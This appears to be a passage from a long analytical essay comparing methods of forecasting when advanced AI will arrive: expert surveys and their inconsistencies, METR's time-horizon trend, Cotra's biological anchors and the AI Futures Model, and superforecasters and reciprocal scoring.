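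These experts disagree widely. Asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. To measure disagreement across many questions, Murphy and colleagues split the total variance of the forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

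Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total uncertainty, and uncertainty within individual forecasts accounted for the other 49%. A policymaker who consulted only one expert would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty. Profession explains little of the disagreement, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average.

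A panel's answers are easy to misreport, as one widely quoted result shows. The Forecasting Research Institute's original paper reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, the scenario closest to what the heads of AI companies predict. But the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it, or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would. After readers pointed this out, the institute revised both the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

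In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

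This implies about a 40% chance by 2050, not an even one, because an 80% chance that it happens at all is multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if so. (Multiplying medians is only approximate.) The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2058, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. That is more than a decade later than the AI authors' 2047, although the panel's event sounds easier. It covers only non-physical work, and the AI may cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces. The requirement that a majority of the panel agree that the event has happened may explain part of the difference.

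Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, its results can show whether individuals change their minds. In the first and eighth waves, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

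### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

The 2023 survey contains the best evidence of how firm such opinions are. Respondents gave a date of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

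*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations without settling on one. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The preprint suggests that people may have pictured occupations as physical work, or may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, though they were told to consider only feasibility. The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants, AI researchers and a job likely to be among the last that machines take over. This last explanation would be the most damaging, because it would mean that a few minutes of thinking about particular jobs can move a forecast by decades.

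The curve-fitting may exaggerate the gap. Half the respondents gave probabilities for periods of up to 50 years, so for anyone still below 50% at 50 years, the 50% date comes from the shape of the fitted curve. The exact year 2116 is therefore nearly meaningless. But the gap also appears at dates that respondents considered directly, since the combined forecast reaches 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

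Answers about when machines could replace AI researchers, the job that matters most to an intelligence explosion, were just as inconsistent. In 2016, researchers educated in Europe expected this in about 80 years, and those educated in North America in about 124. Both figures are far longer than the 45 years that the whole sample gave for machines that can do everything.

Asking for dates rather than probabilities also changes the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those given dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The gap is slightly larger than the ten to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give as the usual effect of such differences in wording. A person with a definite forecast would answer both versions consistently, because both answers describe points on the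 same curve. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the survey team gave them equal weight, which produced a combined forecast of 2047.

Most researchers seem not to have a date in mind before someone asks. They work one out on the spot, and the wording of the question influences their answer. A larger sample does not remove this effect, because it reduces only the error from surveying some researchers and not others. Depending on which of the two questions one reads, the typical AI researcher either does or does not expect full automation this century.

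Changes between waves deserve more trust than the dates, because the wording stayed the same. In 2023, even the respondents who gave the later dates put HLMI 34 years away, closer than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast. So opinion did shift in the year ChatGPT became popular. But researchers may not have learned anything specific about the path to HLMI, since their forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average. Of the 18 tasks that had also been in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since then, while the date for doing all tasks had moved earlier. Respondents therefore can't have based that date on their forecasts for particular tasks.

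### Who answers

Many people who receive a survey about superintelligence ignore it, and those who think the idea is confused have the most reason to. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and called it "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom sent personal appeals to 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. One gave a later date than the median of that person's group and two gave earlier dates, which is too few to show anything. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, warns of a similar problem, since people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

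Researchers have tried several remedies. Grace and colleagues left the topic out of their invitation, then compared respondents with a sample of people who had not replied. They found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. In 2023 the team again kept its invitations vague, and it offered everyone $50 after payment raised the response rate in a trial. Payment should help because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply.

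Murphy and colleagues measured the bias in their panel. They counted 28% of respondents as having ties to Effective Altruism, a movement devoted to improving the world as effectively as possible, against 14% of the people invited. These figures include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The team then weighted the responses so that the panel resembled the invited group in age, affiliation and several other traits, and the main results hardly changed. This is reassuring about the traits they measured, but weighting can't correct for an interest in AI forecasts that led some economists to reply and others to ignore the email.

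### Did the surveys dress up older beliefs?

Fisher and Severini argue that beliefs about the singularity were so common in the AI community that Bostrom's surveys probably measured those beliefs and gave them an "air of scientific credibility". They point out that about 68% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

Müller and Bostrom reported each group's answers separately, so readers can check how much this mattered. Of their 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants are committed to pursuing it. That group's median date for HLMI was 2040. The median was 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, most of whom probably did not know the pollsters. The other two groups' medians were 2048 and 2050. The largest group thus seems to have pulled the overall date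 about ten years earlier, which is too small a shift to change Bostrom's estimate of "mid-century".

The groups differed much more about what would follow HLMI. The conference-goers gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of it, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. The charge is a serious one for this claim, which is the closest to an intelligence explosion.

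Broader samples give later dates than 2040. Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey put HLMI around 2061. They compared it with a 2017 survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a wider range of specialists almost the same question. Walsh's AI experts gave a median of 2061 and his roboticists 2065, while the comparable figure for Grace's sample was 2057. The harder definition of HLMI explains some of the difference from Müller and Bostrom's date, but perhaps not all of it. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of the 123 people who answered said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Kurzweil had published *The Singularity Is Near* a year earlier, so he had evidently not persuaded the whole field.

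Wider samples can't show where researchers got their beliefs. But if most AI researchers had taken theirs from Kurzweil, they would presumably have adopted his timetable too. He expected human-level machines by 2029, whereas the researchers in the 2016 survey gave a date three decades later. Some of these expectations also predate the singularity movement. In 1972, eleven years before Vinge's article in *Omni*, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. One question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it considered the risk negligible, and most of the rest considered it substantial.

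## The case for measured trends and explicit models

When a change in wording moves a survey's forecast date by 17 years, nobody can say exactly why, because the respondents never had to explain their reasoning. With a published curve or model, a critic can replace one assumption, repeat the calculation and see how much the answer changes. Such checks are useful only if past trends contain information about the future.

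### How predictable technology costs have been

The best general evidence that they do comes from *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), in which Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and solar panels. They assumed that a technology's cost falls by a constant average percentage each year, with random shocks. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually large drop the cost keeps falling from its new, lower level.

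The model gives the size of the error to expect, as well as a forecast. Suppose σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, measured on the logarithm of the cost, and a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of data. In the simplest version, the forecast for *τ* years ahead has an error with variance

σ²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term represents shocks that have yet to happen. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the slope, and it grows faster because a mistake about the slope adds up every year. With ten years of data, the typical error is about 1σ one year ahead, 4.5σ ten years ahead and 7.7σ twenty years ahead. In Farmer and Lafond's full version, part of each year's shock also carries over into the next, which makes the errors larger.

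They tested the formula by hindcasting. For each technology, they took every possible starting year, forecast later costs using only the data up to that year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The further ahead they forecast, the larger the errors were, roughly as the formula implies. Once they adjusted for how volatile each technology was, errors from very different industries followed the same distribution.

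So an extrapolator can give realistic error bars, and simple trends have been useful over a decade or so. However, Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, so their result applies only to well-established trends. They also studied the costs of existing products, whereas a forecaster of an intelligence explosion needs a trend in what AI systems can do, and must then decide what level of ability would be enough to cause one.

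### METR's time horizon

The trend that forecasters use most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate.
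2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones.
4. It plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits a trend.

The logistic curve can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If β is 1, the model's 80% horizon is only a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is why the choice of success rate matters so much. A 50% horizon doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and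 had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models released since 2024 have improved faster, with a doubling time closer to four months. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure cited in the introduction to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein. A working month is about 167 hours, which is roughly 35 times as long, or 5.1 doublings. The horizon would reach a working month in late 2028 if each doubling takes seven months (36 months in total), or in mid-2027 if each takes four (about 20 months). If the right target is a working year instead, that adds another 3.6 doublings, which would take 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one.

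The starting point for extrapolation is less certain than it looks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee notes that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He gives four minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023. A line through just those two models gives a doubling time of 4.7 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, 5.6 months if it is 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it is 66. The recent acceleration could therefore be partly due to measurement error, as Lee warns, though progress on other benchmarks also sped up over the same period.

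The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set in January, but only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had lengths measured by timing people. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse when the work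 required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

### What the task set leaves out

That weakness matters for an intelligence explosion because deciding which research is worth doing is part of the work AI would have to take over. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that software can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and vague goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. METR also compares the agents with someone new to the project, who takes longer than an experienced employee.

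In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that METR timed too few people and recruited them from its own network. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His objection is weaker against the slope of METR's trend than against its level. If the people METR timed took twice as long as they should have on every task, every model's true horizon would be half as long, and any forecast date would be later by one doubling time, or four to seven months. The slope would be wrong only if the bias varied with task length. It may, because METR seems to have used more skilled people on the longer tasks. They would have finished faster, making those tasks look shorter than they are, and METR would have understated the growth.

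Figures from real work support the criticism that the level of METR's time horizons is too high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of around three hours or less, whereas METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly exaggerate what AI can do. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply.

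The growth is less disappointing at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Real work may therefore be following a similar trend from a lower starting point, except where a company needs high reliability.

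### Anchoring a forecast to the brain

Before anyone had measured time horizons, forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need. Kurzweil compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system as capable as the brain. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

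The calculation starts with the brain's computing speed, which Cotra put at around 10¹⁵ operations per second. She then estimated the computation needed for training in six ways, which she called biological anchors. The smallest was the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The largest was the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. The other four fell in between and relied mostly on how much data neural networks need. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution for the training computation needed.

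She next forecast how much computation a developer could afford each year, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. A better algorithm achieves the same result with less computation, so forecasters count it as extra computing power and call the total effective compute. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that falls within what a developer could afford by then. Her median was about 2050.

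The weights on the anchors matter most, because the anchors differ by 17 powers of ten. No measurement shows which anchor is right. If affordable effective compute grew fourfold every year, it would take 1.7 years to grow by one power of ten and 28 years to grow from the smallest anchor to the largest.

Tom Davidson extended the method in 2023 to include the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises his calculation. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much more effective compute is needed to automate all of them than to automate 20% of them. As AI takes over more tasks, it adds to the research effort. An equation from growth economics converts that effort into better software, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Better software and more hardware raise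 effective compute, which automates more tasks, and the calculation repeats.

Davidson's date depends mostly on his estimate of the compute needed for full automation, which he took from Cotra's method. The suddenness of the change depends mostly on how much more compute 100% automation needs than 20%. If it needs 10,000 times as much and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years, or less once AI contributes to that growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's own settings.

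Both dates now look too late to many forecasters, and because the models are explicit, we can see why. Astral Codex Ten judges that the anchors fit the progress since 2020 well. But spending on computing and progress in algorithms both grew faster than the forecasters had assumed. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against figures from the research group Epoch AI, based on real data from 2020 to 2025. AI Futures Project reports that with updated inputs, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A reader could not correct a lone expert's guess of "2050" in this way. Still, the model's dates are imprecise, since the same equations produced answers more than a decade apart.

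### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed recent forecast, is a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The team wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also published calculations of when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to match a company's best programmer while working 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers.

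They reached that date in two ways. First, they extended METR's trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. This gave January 2027 if doublings kept getting faster and September 2028 if they didn't. Second, they estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and added time for each remaining gap between the test and real work. This gave a median of December 2028.

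The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028 for the superhuman coder, and the forecaster Eli Lifland's was 2030. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced these calculations with a single model that distinguishes several milestones that casual discussion often treats as one.

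| Milestone | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would sooner rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
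| Superintelligence | AI surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

To forecast when the automated coder will arrive, the model starts with METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon needed to fully automate coding. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the chance that later doublings of the horizon come more easily. Each input has a range of plausible values. The model draws one value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of dates.

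The step from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less here, because a company has limited computing power for experiments.

Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on two opposing effects. AI with better taste does research faster, but new ideas become harder to find. Suppose capability doubles *r* times whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each new doubling of capability then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If the researchers are AI systems whose output has also doubled, they get through it twice as fast, and the time per doubling changes by the factor

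*b* = 2^(1/*r*) / 2

When *b* is below 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. The *AI 2027* calculations used values of *r* that put *b* between 0.64 and 0.78. In the new model, the corresponding factor has a median of about 1.2 when better taste is the only source of progress. Ten doublings take about 3.2 times as long as the first one if *b* is 0.7, and 26 times as long if it is 1.2. Lifland's version gives a 38% chance that *b* is below 1, so it allows for both a takeoff lasting months and an explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives. Kokotajlo trusts this part of the model less than the dates for automated coding.

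### What moved the dates

Between April 2025 and November 2026 the group's dates moved later and then earlier. The table shows each forecaster's overall judgement, which includes adjustments for things the model omits.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main change in the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | First version |
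| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster doubling of time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speedup and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Estimated speedup of AI progress |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable, since an automated coder can be slower and more expensive to run than a superhuman coder. For the superhuman coder, the December model gave a date five years later than the fastest version of the April calculation with every input at its median, more because of corrections than new evidence. About two of those years came from reducing the effect of AI's help with research. The April calculation had mistakenly left out the increasing difficulty of finding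 software improvements, and a bug had exaggerated how much intermediate systems would help. Revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about one year.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast in 2018 was that general AI would arrive around 2070. By late 2020 his median was 2030, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. These early changes came before the group had any model.

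In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, after METR revised its tasks and measured newer models. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needed, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's data support the new doubling time, but the lower target is a personal judgement. Lowering the target removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.

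By August the group wanted an input with a clearer endpoint. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added revenue and their favourite measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

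Anyone who disputes the starting uplift can substitute a different value. A METR study earlier in the year found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

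The November revision followed METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI progress was running at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even under Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance. When the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which it occurred, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Adding the condition that the speedup had been only 1.2 times in May made the dates later. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

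All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that dominates top experts before 2028 at 35–65%. If a model assigns less than 4% to what the evidence seems to show, either something unlikely happened or the model is wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the evidence corrects the model's inputs but not its equations, and the authors' search for the error was still inconclusive when they published. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also suspects that much of the revision was overdue.

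### Judgement in the choice of inputs

Critics object that a model like this makes its authors' hunches look like measurements. titotal made the most detailed case in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A central objection was to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the last. The series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, however short the horizon was at the start. The measured horizon of current models then hardly affects the forecast date, although it was supposed to be the main evidence.

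In response to titotal, the authors agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of their model, and that their RE-Bench forecasts fitted poorly with the horizon trend. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating doublings. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for general AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

They kept the accelerating curve itself because, they argue, AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, and a horizon that grows only exponentially never becomes infinite. This supports acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or how strong it is. Kokotajlo calculated in December 2025 that a plain exponential would put the automated coder in 2034, five years later than his usual settings, or in 2030 if the doubling time were four months. The group says that only some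 of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

People who share the data can still choose different inputs. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* forecasts, expects the same developments much later. Its forecasters think that real-world experiments, which can take weeks or years, will delay AI research more than the scenario assumes, and that programmers need to know a great deal about their organisation. Outsiders have also rebuilt the *AI 2027* model, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version by one of its researchers.

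In August, Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements, because the same few people chose the level each measure had to reach. The revenue method shows how much that choice matters. In December 2025 the group extrapolated AI companies' revenue from $20 billion, growing 4.1 times a year, and the projection reached $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the group conceded that earlier fast-growing technology industries had all levelled off and that nobody knows what revenue would indicate general AI.

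A similar dispute arose over how closely events were following *AI 2027*. In April 2026 the authors put the average pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while coding uplift stood at only 17% of the authors' prediction. One of the *AI 2027* team pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's. Revenue shows that customers value the products, but it doesn't measure how much faster AI researchers work. The team bases its figures for that speedup largely on estimates by AI companies' own employees, which it thinks are probably too high.

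## The case for forecasters with a scored record

Even a fully published model depends on judgement about its inputs, so it helps to know whose judgement has been right before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades collecting probabilities from forecasters and checking them against the outcomes. His results are the main reason some people trust a superforecaster's date for advanced AI more than an AI researcher's.

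### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock described his first research programme in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the mid-1980s, he collected roughly 28,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth staying the same, speeding up or slowing down, and the expert gave each a probability. Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with rules that anyone could apply. One rule gave every outcome a one-third chance, and others assumed that past frequencies or recent trends would continue.

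Tetlock's experts did about as well as the one-third rule and worse than the statistical rules. In their own fields they were hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders. Those who explained most events with one big idea did worst, particularly on long-range questions in their speciality. Experts who often appeared in the media also tended to do worse than obscure ones. These results are a reason to trust visionaries' forecasts less, since visionaries are usually famous for one big idea. They are weaker evidence about AI researchers, because Tetlock's experts were forecasting wars and elections, not a technology they were building themselves.

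### How Tetlock found the superforecasters

The second programme began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, started a four-year forecasting tournament with about 500 questions, most of which resolved within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing groups, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to about an hour of training in probability and some to work in teams. Training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and teams beat individuals.

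After each year, Tetlock and Mellers picked the most accurate 2% of forecasters as superforecasters and tracked their accuracy on new questions. About 70% stayed at the top, compared with the roughly 2% expected if luck alone had put them there. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

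This is the strongest evidence for a general skill at forecasting, because the researchers chose the people first and tested them afterwards. In Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a participant in the project estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from lucky guesses. Those questions took nine months to resolve, but questions about 2050 would not resolve until then.

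### Scoring a question nobody can resolve

To score forecasts without waiting for the outcome, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed scoring forecasters against one another. The organiser divides people with good records into two groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. If Anna expects the other group to research a question carefully and get it right, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth.

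Suppose Anna thinks that some kind of AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and expects the other group's median to be 40% as well. She can then be honest and win. But if she expects the others to say 20%, an honest answer gives her an expected squared error of (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04, and a false answer of 20% gives her none. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters also care about being right. If *α* is the weight Anna puts on the truth and *π* the weight she puts on the prize, her best answer is

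*f* = (*α* × 40% + *π* × 20%) / (*α* + *π*)

If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she will answer 25%.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for knowing what other people think, whether or not those people are right. Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting only forecasters with strong records, so that nobody expects the other group to be biased. For a question about AI in 2050, this remedy depends on whether a strong record on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, which is in doubt.

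The method also discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will find most useful facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure article, but not for a confidential result inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

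Laziness is another danger. In one of their examples, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. They will settle on the careful answer only if they know that at least one of them will do the work regardless. Friends in opposite groups could also agree on their answers in advance.

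Karger and colleagues tested whether rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters works as well as rewarding them for accuracy. They recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the panel, and a third entered a random draw. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. Rewarding matches therefore worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

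However, the panel was itself competing for accuracy prizes on the same questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this makes the experiment closer to proxy scoring, in which the organiser scores people against a trusted estimate, than to two groups guessing about each other. The experiment shows that people will work to match good forecasters, but not that two groups will reach the truth when neither will ever be scored against actual outcomes.

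### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried reciprocal scoring on long-range questions in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four months they forecast first alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other people's forecasts.

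Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Participants gave these dates directly, as forecasts of when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Only about 24 experts answered, nine of them AI specialists.

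Hadshar also gives a much later date for transformative AI, about 2080, which nobody in the tournament forecast. The analysts calculated it by putting some of the superforecasters' other forecasts into Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, while keeping Cotra's own estimate of how much computation training would need. It would therefore be wrong to cite 2080 as the superforecasters' forecast.

Despite their good record, the superforecasters gave inconsistent answers, as AI researchers do in surveys. After the tournament, 78 of them gave a median chance of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Their median for the same event by 2100 was 3%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them must have contradicted themselves. They also gave only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive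 by 2070, although their date for "advanced AI" was 2060. The organisers paid no accuracy prizes for this later survey, which may have made respondents careless.

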